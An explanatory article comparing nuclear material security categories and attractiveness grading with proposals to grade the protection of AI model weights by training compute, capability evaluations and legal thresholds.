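# Grading the protection of AI model weights: nuclear material categories compared with capability tiers

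## How does nuclear security decide how much protection a material gets?

Under the graded approach used in nuclear security, protection should be proportionate to the consequences of theft or sabotage. Governments sort nuclear material into Categories I, II and III and require a different set of guards, barriers and controls for each. Category I, the material a thief could most directly turn into a nuclear explosive, gets the strictest protection.

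Companies that build advanced AI systems, and some of the governments that regulate them, want a similar rule for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some weights would give a thief nothing beyond what a free download offers, while others might help a criminal group break into a power grid's control systems. A developer has to decide how much to spend on security before anyone attempts a theft. Nuclear regulators have graded assets by consequence for about fifty years, so their method is a natural one to examine. A nuclear site manager can work out a storeroom's category from the mass and composition of its material and a page of rules, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent of those rules.

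Nuclear security grades protection because protecting all material equally would be either unaffordable or too weak. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and the nuclear power industry uses tens of thousands of tonnes of it a year, almost none of which would work in a bomb without extensive further processing. No state could afford to put all of it under armed guard. If a state spread its guards evenly, the few kilograms that matter most would be protected by little more than a locked warehouse. The *Research Update* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the graded approach as giving the most stringent security to weapons-usable material and less to lower-consequence targets.

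Experts at the forum's 2025 workshops on nuclear security repeatedly named two outcomes as the gravest. One was the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be used in a nuclear device. The other was sabotage that severely harms people and the environment by releasing radiation. The three categories grade material for protection against theft. Regulators judge the sabotage risk separately, by what a facility could release, so a power reactor needs heavy protection even though its fuel would be of little use to a bomb maker.

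### The category table

The most widely used version of the categories comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy. It appears in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known by its document number, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The recommendations are non-binding guidance for states and their regulators, but many governments regard them as authoritative, and some have put them into national regulations or into agreements with one another, according to Lackner (2025) in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*. Many regulators say they follow the spirit of the document without following every word. Lackner traces the recommendations back to a first set from March 1972, which the agency expanded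 in 1975 and has revised five times since. Another revision, deliberately limited in scope, has been under way since early 2025. The category table in the international treaty on physical protection also comes from an early version, according to Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) in *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*.

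The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, reprints the Revision 5 table in *Appendix M to Part 110*. The table's entries for unirradiated material are as follows.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
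| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at least 10% but below 20% | No quantity | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched above natural but less than 10% | No quantity | No quantity | 10 kg or more |

Three of the five rows depend on enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges, and the word also refers to the resulting percentage. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent.

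The more uranium-235 in the mixture, the less uranium a bomb needs. DFAT puts the theoretical range for a nuclear device at 10 to 100 percent uranium-235. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, while "weapons-grade" usually means 93 percent or more. Regulators had to set a threshold somewhere, but a bomb gets steadily heavier and harder to build as enrichment falls, with no abrupt change at 20 percent.

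The weights in the uranium rows refer to the uranium-235 alone. Five kilograms of uranium-235 means about 5.4 kg of uranium at 93 percent enrichment, but 25 kg at 20 percent. A small difference in enrichment can therefore move a stock by two categories. A store with 25 kg of uranium at exactly 20 percent holds 5 kg of uranium-235 and is in Category I. At 19.75 percent, the same 25 kg would hold 4.94 kg of uranium-235 in the middle enrichment band, which would put the store in Category III. Enrichment limits how high a category a stock of uranium can reach, and quantity determines its category within that limit. A site with several tonnes of the 19.75 percent material would be in Category II and could never reach Category I by adding more. Below 10 percent, uranium can't go above Category III.

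Plutonium has lower limits than uranium-235 because a bomb needs less of it. The critical mass of a material is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For a bare metal sphere, it is roughly 10 kg for plutonium-239, 15 kg for uranium-233 and 50 kg for nearly pure uranium-235. Compressing the sphere, or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons back, lowers all three figures. The limits in the table are rounded regulatory figures, well below the bare-sphere masses and not closely proportional to them. Uranium-233, for example, has the same limits as plutonium although its critical mass is somewhat larger.

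The notes to the table in the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* cover cases that the rows leave out. "Unirradiated" includes material that has been in a reactor, as long as its radiation is no more than 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. A whole-body dose of about 4 or 5 grays kills roughly half of the people exposed if they are not treated, and someone carrying off fuel well above the 1 gray per hour limit would receive that much within hours. Irradiated fuel has its own row, based on international transport considerations, and a state may choose a different category for it domestically. Fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into the reactor may drop by one category while its radiation stays above 1 gray per hour at one metre. Specialists use the word "attractiveness" for how readily someone could turn a material into an explosive device, given its form, purity and radiation.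 The table excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, a type used in heat sources for spacecraft. Quantities too small for Category III should still be protected "in accordance with prudent management practice".

### Adding up a mixed holding

Each row of the table covers one material, but many sites hold several. If a manager graded each stock separately, a site could hold just under the Category I limit for plutonium and just under the limit for highly enriched uranium, and still count as Category II. A thief who took both stocks would have more than enough material to qualify as Category I.

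American rules deal with this by converting everything into a single number. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.2 Definitions* set the Category I line at 5,000 grams, computed as:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts towards the first term. American regulators call the three eligible materials "strategic special nuclear material", and a stock with a total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity".

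A site might have 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kg of plutonium. Each material alone is in Category II, because the uranium is below the 5 kg threshold for Category I and the plutonium is below the 2 kg threshold. Their weighted total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 5,500 grams, which is above 5,000 grams, so the site is in Category I.

The factor of 2.5 is 5 kg divided by 2 kg, the two Category I limits. Dividing the whole formula by 5,000 turns it into a sum of fractions, each stock divided by its own limit, and a total of 1 or more is Category I. In the example, the uranium is three-fifths of a Category I quantity and the plutonium is half of one, so the total is 1.1. A site with 4,900 g of uranium-235 would need only 40 g of plutonium to reach Category I, although 40 g of plutonium by itself is near the bottom of Category III.

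The thresholds for the lower categories work the same way with different factors, according to the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material). For Category II, the total must exceed 1,000 g and the factor is 2, because the single-material limits are 1,000 g and 500 g. For Category III, the total must exceed 15 g, and all materials count equally because each has the same 15 g limit. If a site has 600 g of uranium-235 and 250 g of plutonium, each stock alone is Category III, but the weighted total is 600 + (2 × 250) = 1,100 g, which puts the site in Category II.

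In Britain, by contrast, a site counts each type of material across all its buildings, grades each type separately, and takes the highest category it finds, according to the Nuclear Institute, a professional body for the British nuclear sector. Under the IAEA's limits, the site with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium would be in Category II by the British method and Category I by the American one. Both methods guard against the simplest evasion, dividing a stock between neighbouring buildings. The British count covers the whole site, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the NRC can treat locations that are close enough together as one for this purpose.

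These rules can change, and in June 2026 the NRC published a broad proposal to revise its security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists criticises the proposal in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, but supports its provision for stronger protection against theft of high-assay low-enriched uranium. This reactor fuel contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. The group says the NRC now recognises that the fuel is more dangerous than the agency had assumed.

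### What a category changes on the ground

Each category comes with its own security requirements. According to the NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material*, Category I facilities face stricter requirements than the others because they pose greater risks. The American definitions show how specific these requirements can be. For example, one type of fence that qualifies as a physical barrier must be at least eight feet high, made of No. 11 gauge wire or heavier, and topped with three or more strands of barbed wire on brackets angled between 30 and 45 degrees from the vertical.

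At a site with Category I material, a fence encloses a protected area, and the operator controls access to it. Inside is a material access area, a vault or building whose roof, walls and floor are all physical barriers. The vault has no windows and is built to delay anyone trying to break in. Armed guards patrol the site, and each shift has a tactical response team whose duties leave it free to respond immediately. Anyone who works near the material without an escort first goes through a background check, which under American rules includes fingerprints, criminal records, employment history, education and personal references. Close to the material, a two-person rule ensures that nobody is alone with it, so an employee who wanted to steal some would need a colleague to help or look away.

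Lower categories need much less protection. Category III material may be kept in a controlled access area, a clearly marked space with some control over who enters, and an unarmed watchman may guard it. The savings are considerable, since an armed force on duty around the clock needs several people for every post.

These measures work as a sequence, which the Frontier Model Forum summarises as detection, delay and response. Cameras and alarms reveal an intruder, barriers slow the intruder down, and guards arrive before the theft is complete. Barriers only postpone the loss if no guards are coming, and a fast response team is of little use if the alarm goes off after the thief has left. Defence in depth complements this sequence by placing several independent layers around a target, so that no single failure exposes it. A higher category generally means more layers, longer delays and a stronger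 response.

States differ in how they turn a material's category into security requirements. Some regulators prescribe the measures, down to the height of the fence. Others set a performance standard and require the operator to show that the site can meet it. Lackner notes that Revision 5 leaves this choice to each state, and that more advanced nuclear states often lean at least partly towards performance standards. A performance standard must also specify what the protection has to withstand, which the material's category does not.

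### The attacker is a separate input

The category describes how bad a theft would be. States describe who might attempt one separately, in a design basis threat, which sets out the numbers, skills and equipment of the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat. A hypothetical one might specify six people with rifles, a truck and explosives, helped by one employee who knows the alarm system. States usually keep the real ones secret. The American definitions distinguish three methods such attackers might use: force (violence), stealth (trying to conceal that anything is happening) and deceit (false papers or some other appearance of authorised access).

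A site's designers need both inputs, and either can change without the other. If a research reactor replaces its highly enriched fuel with fuel enriched below 20 percent, the fuel's category falls, even though local criminals are as capable as before. If cheap drones come onto the market, the plutonium in a vault is no more dangerous, but attackers can now look over the fence, and the protection may need to change. Lackner cites advances in drones since 2011 among her reasons for revising the IAEA's recommendations. Revision 5 already advises states to update their protection as the threat changes, and she proposes adding an explicit reference to new technologies.

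A material's category should be decided separately from the strength of the attackers a country expects. A peaceful country with little organised crime may be right to expect weaker attackers, but it would be wrong to place its 2 kg of plutonium in Category II for that reason, because a thief could take the plutonium across a border and use it elsewhere. The same distinction applies to AI. The best-known security scale, RAND's five levels, defines each level by the class of attacker it should stop, so it does not specify which models belong at which level.

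### What would go in the table for model weights?

Model weights are stored as a very large file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Producing the file can take months of work on thousands of specialised chips, but running the finished model takes far less hardware, so a thief gets the result of that work without having to repeat it. A company that offers a model through its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this when somebody runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

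Model weights differ from plutonium in ways that affect any attempt to grade them. The next inventory should reveal a theft of plutonium, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Police can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a file. The most awkward difference for the table is what amount means. Half a kilogram of plutonium is a quarter of a Category I quantity, and a thief would have to come back for the rest. One complete copy of the weights gives a thief everything they need, and a second copy adds very little to the danger.

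The protective measures do not carry over neatly either. A fence does not stop an intruder who comes in over a network, and nuclear guidance was slow to address that kind of attack. Lackner counts only two places in Revision 5 that mention cyber attack. AI developers might borrow the step that comes before choosing protective measures, in which a regulator assesses an asset and assigns it a grade.

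The Frontier Model Forum argues that the main obstacle for someone who wants a nuclear weapon is getting good material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. This is why basing protection on the weight of the material works so well. A language model instead gives its user knowledge and skilled labour, and how much harm these make possible depends on the task, what the user could already do, and what else the user would need.

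One measurement available to developers is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Like a weight in grams, it is a single number, and a developer can estimate it from its own records without testing the model. But it does not directly measure what a thief could do with the model.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a given field. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or have one group of volunteers plan a laboratory procedure with the model and another group with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results estimates uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. Developers can then set a capability threshold, a described ability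 that triggers stricter safeguards once a model reaches it. Deciding whether a model "gives substantial help to a novice" takes much more judgement than weighing plutonium to see whether it reaches the 2 kg line.

Such tests are hard to write when the relevant facts are secret. According to the Frontier Model Forum, much of the information about real threats and weak points at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified, and without it AI developers struggle to design effective evaluations or decide what level of ability should count as a risk.

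A category table for weights would need an equivalent to the nuclear table's entry "plutonium, 2 kg or more". It might be a number of FLOP, a score on an evaluation, a described ability, or some combination with its own version of the 2.5 factor. Which of these could a developer use to place one set of weights in Category I and another in Category III?

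## Why were quantity and enrichment not enough?

Two kilograms of plutonium is a Category I quantity whether it is solid metal or dissolved in 20,000 litres of acid, because the category table goes by mass and, for uranium, by enrichment. A thief could carry the metal away in a coat pocket, but would need a tanker lorry to steal the acid and a chemical plant to recover the plutonium. Regulators care about how soon and how easily a thief could turn the material into an explosive device, and mass and enrichment are proxies for that.

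DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* lists critical mass, heat, stray neutrons, radiation and chemical form among the factors that affect how hard it is to make a weapon from nuclear material. The paper is about IAEA inspections, which check that states are not diverting civilian material to weapons, but most of the physics is the same for a thief. Plutonium that gives off a lot of heat makes a device harder to design, and plutonium that spontaneously emits many neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, which makes the yield hard to predict.

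The chemical form of stolen material determines how much work it takes to turn it into usable metal. DFAT ranks pure metal as the easiest to use, followed by compounds such as oxides, then mixed compounds, and finally spent fuel and vitrified waste (waste melted into glass). It estimates that weapons made from the plutonium in mixed-oxide reactor fuel would cost about 8 times as much as weapons made from highly enriched uranium, or about 60 times as much if the plutonium came from reprocessing spent fuel. These estimates are for states, and a small group would face different costs, but the difference between the two figures comes largely from the form of the material.

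### Attractiveness levels A to E

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, and it grades its own material by attractiveness as well as quantity. The method is in a technical standard, DOE's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2019), also known as DOE-STD-1194-2019. Horowitz (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, quotes its five levels:

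- Level A is weapons and test devices, including partly assembled ones that someone could finish with commercially available parts.
- Level B is pure material in which more than half the atoms are plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. A thief could cast or shape it into a device without any chemistry.
- Level C is high-grade material that converts to metal with relatively little processing.
- Level D is more dilute or less pure, and takes longer or more complex processing.
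- Level E is everything else that DOE has to account for.

An earlier edition, DOE's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011), has a decision tree for levels B to E. For plutonium, the tree first separates solids from solutions, and a solution's level depends on its concentration. A solid is Level E if it contains no more than 0.1 percent plutonium by weight, and Level D if it contains between 0.1 and 10 percent. From 10 percent upwards, compounds are Level C, while a metal is Level B if plutonium makes up more than half of it by both weight and number of atoms. One of DOE's worked examples is a set of plutonium-zirconium alloy plates, which are Level B because they are 90 percent plutonium by weight and 77 percent by number of atoms. The two percentages differ because a plutonium atom weighs more than twice as much as a zirconium atom.

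The quantity then determines the category. Appendix B of the 2011 standard has the same plutonium limits as DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced most of the department's earlier security orders in August 2026. DOE also has a Category IV for holdings too small or too unattractive for Category III.

| Form of the plutonium | Level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV | Grade of 5 kg |
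|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure metal | B | 2 kg or more | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | 0.2 kg to under 0.4 kg | Under 0.2 kg | I |
| Solution, 25 g/L or more | C | 6 kg or more | 2 kg to under 6 kg | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | Under 0.4 kg | II |
| Solution, 1 to 25 g/L | D | No quantity | 16 kg or more | 3 kg to under 16 kg | Under 3 kg | III |
| Solution, under 1 g/L | E | No quantity | No quantity | No quantity | Any reportable quantity | IV |

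A 5 kg piece of plutonium metal takes up about a quarter of a litre and is in Category I. Dissolved at 50 grams per litre, the same plutonium fills 100 litres and is in Category II. At 10 grams per litre, it fills 500 litres and is in Category III. At half a gram per litre, it fills 10,000 litres, about a third of a large road tanker, and is in Category IV. Under the NRC's table, all four are in Category I.

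The Category I limit for Level C is three times the limit for Level B, so 3 kg of plutonium in a concentrated solution counts the same as 1 kg of metal. Level D material cannot be placed above Category II, whatever the quantity. A tonne of plutonium at 10 grams per litre would fill 100,000 litres and still be in Category II. That ceiling makes sense if a thief would have to concentrate the solution after stealing it. It is harder to defend at a plant with its own equipment for concentrating solutions, where an insider might concentrate the material before stealing it.

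The boundaries between levels are also somewhat arbitrary. Five kilograms of plutonium at 24 grams per litre fills 208 litres and is in Category III. At 26 grams per litre, it fills 192 litres and is in Category II, although it is barely easier to steal.

### Could a formula replace the levels?

Charles Bathke and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of DOE's weapons laboratories, proposed a formula for attractiveness, called the figure of merit. Leaving out its term for radiation, it is:

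F = 1 − log₁₀(M/800 + M × h/4,500)

M is the bare critical mass in kilograms and h is the heat the material gives off, in watts per kilogram. Scores above 2 correspond roughly to Level B, scores between 1 and 2 to Level C, scores between 0 and 1 to Level D, and lower scores to Level E. Plutonium-239 has a critical mass of about 10 kg and gives off about 2 watts per kilogram, so it scores about 2.8. Nearly pure uranium-235 has a critical mass of about 50 kg and gives off almost no heat, so it scores 2.2.

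The constants come from older regulatory thresholds. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has a critical mass of roughly 800 kg, so it scores about 1. A critical mass of plutonium that is 80 percent plutonium-238 gives off roughly 4,500 watts, so it also scores about 1. The formula therefore extends regulators' existing judgements to materials in between, rather than deriving those judgements from physics.

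Specialists disagree most about reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from the spent fuel of ordinary power reactors and contains more neutron-emitting isotopes than weapons-grade plutonium. It scores a little over 2 on the formula above, close to weapons-grade material, but much lower on a second version by Bathke and colleagues that adds a term for neutrons. Which version to use depends on the thief, because a state building an arsenal needs a predictable yield, while a terrorist group might accept almost any nuclear explosion.

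The IAEA treats all plutonium alike unless at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, on the grounds that any other grade could in theory explode. DFAT raised the possibility of separate classes for weapons-grade, ordinary reactor-grade and heavily irradiated plutonium, but also warned against making categories too rigid. The IAEA's approach seems safer for protection against terrorists.

### The discount for radiation

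Spent fuel contains plutonium, but it also gives off enough radiation to injure anyone who tries to steal it. Regulators call such material "self-protecting". The current threshold in the NRC's table is 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding, and fuel above that dose rate may drop by one category.

In 2015 NRC staff reconsidered this threshold in a regulatory basis, the analysis that the agency publishes before drafting a rule. Horowitz reports that they concluded it was probably too low, because attackers might finish the theft before the radiation disabled them. A fatal dose is much smaller than one that disables someone quickly. At 1 gray per hour, a thief who spent half an hour a metre from the fuel would receive half a gray, which would probably have little immediate effect. Five hours of exposure might kill the thief, but only weeks later.

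A 2005 study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Horowitz cites, found that 100 grays per hour would incapacitate a person in about 30 minutes. The total dose would be 50 grays, roughly ten times the dose that kills half of untreated people. The NRC staff proposed a new threshold of 50 grays per hour at one metre. If the total dose were all that mattered, a thief would be incapacitated after about an hour at that rate. Whether that is soon enough to stop a theft depends on how long the theft takes and how close the thief has to get, since the dose rate rises at shorter distances.

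The staff's proposal would have made it harder for material to qualify for reduced protection, but the reduction would have been much larger. Material above 50 grays per hour would have needed no protection against theft, although the rules on sabotage could still apply.

Under the 2011 DOE standard, analysts list the tasks an attacker would have to complete, estimate the time for each, and add up the radiation dose, rather than apply a fixed dose rate. If the attacker would probably collapse before finishing, the site may protect the item as Level E. An item of 100 kg or more that holds less than 2 kg of plutonium may qualify for Level E at a lower radiation level if moving it takes special equipment and the site keeps that equipment locked and alarmed. A thief would need several such items for a bomb, and each one would add to the dose.

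This approach is more realistic than a single number, but it makes the grade depend on assumptions about the attacker. Six people sharing the radiation exposure could finish a job that would disable one person working alone. Two sites could therefore assign different grades to identical fuel, because the grade mixes how bad a theft would be with who might attempt it.

The radiation from spent fuel also fades, and DFAT asks whether the fuel could eventually lose its self-protection, making it easier to divert and reprocess. After the first decade or so, most of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. Fuel at 60 grays per hour would drop below the proposed threshold of 50 grays per hour in about eight years, with nearly all of its plutonium still there. An operator who relies on radiation to justify lighter protection has to keep measuring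 it and needs a plan for when it falls below the threshold.

### The discount for dilution

The NRC staff also wanted a lower grade for material that a thief would have to take in bulk and then purify. They defined a dilution factor for solids as the weight of the plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 divided by the total weight of everything that a thief couldn't quickly strip away by simple mechanical means. A steel container doesn't count towards the total because a thief could open it, so an operator can't lower the grade by using a heavier one.

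A solid would be "moderately dilute" if it contained at least 1 but less than 10 percent plutonium or uranium-233, or at least 1 but less than 20 percent uranium-235. A solution of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium would qualify at concentrations of at least 1 but less than 25 grams per litre. A Category I quantity of plutonium, 2 kg, would be contained in 40 kg of solid at 5 percent, or 200 kg at 1 percent.

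Horowitz compares the protection the staff proposed for moderately dilute Category I material with their proposal for the rest of Category I. For the rest, the site would have to prevent anyone from removing the material. It would need at least ten tactical responders inside the protected area at all times (another page of the staff's document gives the number as eight), a two-person rule, and two bullet-resisting on-site alarm stations.

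For moderately dilute material, the site would only have to detect an attempted theft immediately and delay the thieves long enough for local police to recover the material promptly. It would need armed guards, but no minimum number of them and no tactical responders. The second alarm station could be somewhere else, and the staff didn't list a two-person rule for this class. The site would still need an alarmed vault-type room, barriers against vehicle bombs, searches at the entrance and a security exercise every year. The staff treated these requirements as equivalent to those for Category II.

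Relying on the recovery of stolen material is more reasonable when the material is dilute, because the thief still has to process it chemically. But recovery depends on police, who may arrive late or lose track of the thief.

### Two agencies, two grades

The proposal never became a rule. The NRC's commissioners had partly approved work on an attractiveness-based scheme in 2010. In *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, Harris and Rivers (2016), both NRC staff, described a rule that would require equivalent protection for material at any type of facility. They noted that the agency had last updated its physical protection regulations for these materials more than 30 years earlier. In April 2016 the commissioners suspended the work to consult other agencies.

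When the NRC revived the rulemaking in August 2018, it kept only one part, which would turn the security orders issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 into general regulations. NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (2019), a request for public comment, lists the three objectives that the agency dropped, including the use of new risk findings from national laboratories. Later that year, NRC staff drafted another notice with the same title to end the rulemaking. They estimated that making the rule would cost $770,000 more than it was worth. That estimate covered only the reduced version, so it is weak evidence about whether grading by attractiveness is a good idea. The draft notice contains no technical objection to such grading.

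The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Department of Energy (DOE) can grade the same material differently. The NRC puts uranium oxide that is enriched to 25 percent and contains 6 kg of uranium-235 in Category I, because the enrichment is above 20 percent and the quantity is above 5 kg. DOE puts the same oxide in Category IV, because it treats uranium oxide at this enrichment as Level D, where Category III starts at 8 kg. DOE is sometimes the stricter of the two. It puts 450 grams of plutonium metal in Category II, while the NRC puts it in Category III.

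DOE and the NRC also differ on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. DOE counts it as Level E in any form and quantity, so it never rises above Category IV. Under NRC rules it can reach Category II, and in June 2026 the NRC proposed stronger protection for it. This material is a concern partly because nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to 93 percent is already done. By DFAT's figures, an enrichment plant starting with 5,640 kg of natural uranium does about 4,500 units of work to reach 19.9 percent and about 5,000 in total to reach 93 percent. The last tenth of the work still requires an enrichment plant, which a state might have but a criminal group almost certainly wouldn't.

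The NRC's lack of an attractiveness grade matters most for companies that want to reprocess spent fuel next to a new reactor. Horowitz expects such sites to hold Category I quantities of material in normal operation, some of it dilute enough to justify lighter protection. NRC staff warned in 2009 that full Category I protection might be an undue burden on reprocessing plants. The agency ended its separate work on a reprocessing rule in 2021 because companies showed little interest, so an applicant today would have to argue for lighter protection without a settled rule.

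### Five properties that make the grading workable

Despite these disagreements, a nuclear site manager can grade a storeroom and decide how to guard it. Five properties of the nuclear measures make this possible, and they can be used to test any proposed grade for model weights.

The first is that operators can measure the material with a known error. In areas with Category I or II material, the 2011 DOE standard limits the error on an inventory to 2 percent of the material that moved through or stayed in the area, and to no more than a Category II quantity. In one of its examples, a plant that turns plutonium oxide into metal has an active inventory of 85,000 grams, so the error may be at most 1,700 grams. The actual error is 3,100 grams. The stocktake differs from the books by 2,600 grams, which is more than a Category I quantity of plutonium metal. The measurement is poor, but the operator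 knows the size of the error and has to investigate.

The thresholds between categories also don't change over time. The critical mass of plutonium-239 is the same as it was in 1945, and DOE's limits for plutonium were the same in 2026 as in 2011. A company can therefore build a vault and expect it to suit the same material decades later. But mistakes can also go uncorrected. The NRC's table still includes the 1-gray threshold more than ten years after the agency's own staff found it too low.

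A third property is that the grade tracks the consequence of theft. Mass alone does this well for pure metal, because the thief has little left to do except shape it. For other forms, the grade needs corrections for attractiveness. Experts argue about the size of these corrections but rarely about their direction, because diluting plutonium makes it harder to use and purifying it makes it easier.

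Operators also know what grade of protection they will need before they have to provide it. A plant's design specifies what it will receive and produce, in what form and amounts, so guards and barriers can be in place before the first delivery. For transfers within a site, DOE's 2011 standard suggests that staff approve them in advance, phone ahead, or have the accounting software calculate whether a delivery would push the receiving area into a higher category.

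Finally, DOE has a rule for adding holdings together. It converts Level C plutonium to its metal equivalent by dividing by three, the ratio of the two Category I thresholds, 6 kg and 2 kg. For uranium-235 the thresholds are 20 kg and 5 kg, so it divides by four. DOE's example has three neighbouring Category III areas. Each holds 199 grams of Level B plutonium, and they also hold 1,800, 1,800 and 660 grams of Level C plutonium. The combined total is 597 + 4,260/3 = 2,017 grams, just over the 2,000-gram threshold for Category I.

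DOE applies the conversion only where there are at least 200 grams of Level B material, the minimum for Category III. One more gram of metal in any of the three areas would have put that area in Category II by itself. The 2011 standard also grades plutonium and uranium-235 separately and takes the higher category, whereas the NRC adds them together using its factor of 2.5. Under the 2026 DOE order, sites must consider combining smaller holdings only if the attackers they plan for could gather the material in one place and complete their attack.

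## Could training compute play the part of quantity?

Training compute is a single number, like a weight in grams. To serve as the measure of quantity, it would also need the five properties that make nuclear grading workable: a known measurement error, fixed thresholds, a link to the consequences of theft, a grade known in advance, and a rule for adding holdings together.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a figure that appears in several laws, would take 10,000 of these chips about a year at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

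A developer can also estimate the total before buying any chips. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should look at. Their main evidence is scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, so a developer that cuts compute to avoid a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check how much compute was used without seeing trade secrets.

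The main advantage of using compute to grade the protection of model weights is that developers know the figure early. They set a compute budget at the start of a training run, so they can know months ahead that the finished model will exceed a given threshold. That gives them time to build secure storage and vet staff.

The measurement error is less settled. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, and people disagree about what to include. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of data first (pre-training) and then adjust it with further training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training. A recital in the EU AI Act suggests counting all computation meant to improve the model before release, including that used to generate artificial training data.

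In the examples Heim and Koessler had seen in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent except in one small robotics model. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training would be below a threshold of 10²⁶, but adding another 14 percent for fine-tuning would bring it to 1.08 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little while the largest training runs grow fourfold every year. That is fair for most models, but a developer near the threshold has a reason to leave out fine-tuning.

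### Hooker's objection

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods can substitute for computation. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can be confident that a threshold is set at the right level. Hooker points out that the policies that set thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations didn't justify choosing those figures over higher or lower ones. Regulators rounded the limits for plutonium too, but they could at least start from its critical mass.

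Her most striking examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. However, training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb above, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had only about 1/22 of the weights. This is still a problem for compute as a measure, but a smaller one than the weight counts suggest.

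Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, but it is a strange way to decide how well an asset should be protected from theft, because two kilograms of plutonium are just as dangerous after a neighbour acquires twenty.

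Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they disagree with Hooker about whether a crude measure can still be useful.

### The lines in law

Legislators have mostly settled on two figures, 10²⁵ in Europe and 10²⁶ in the United States.

| Rule | Training compute | What it triggers | Status |
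|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
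| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
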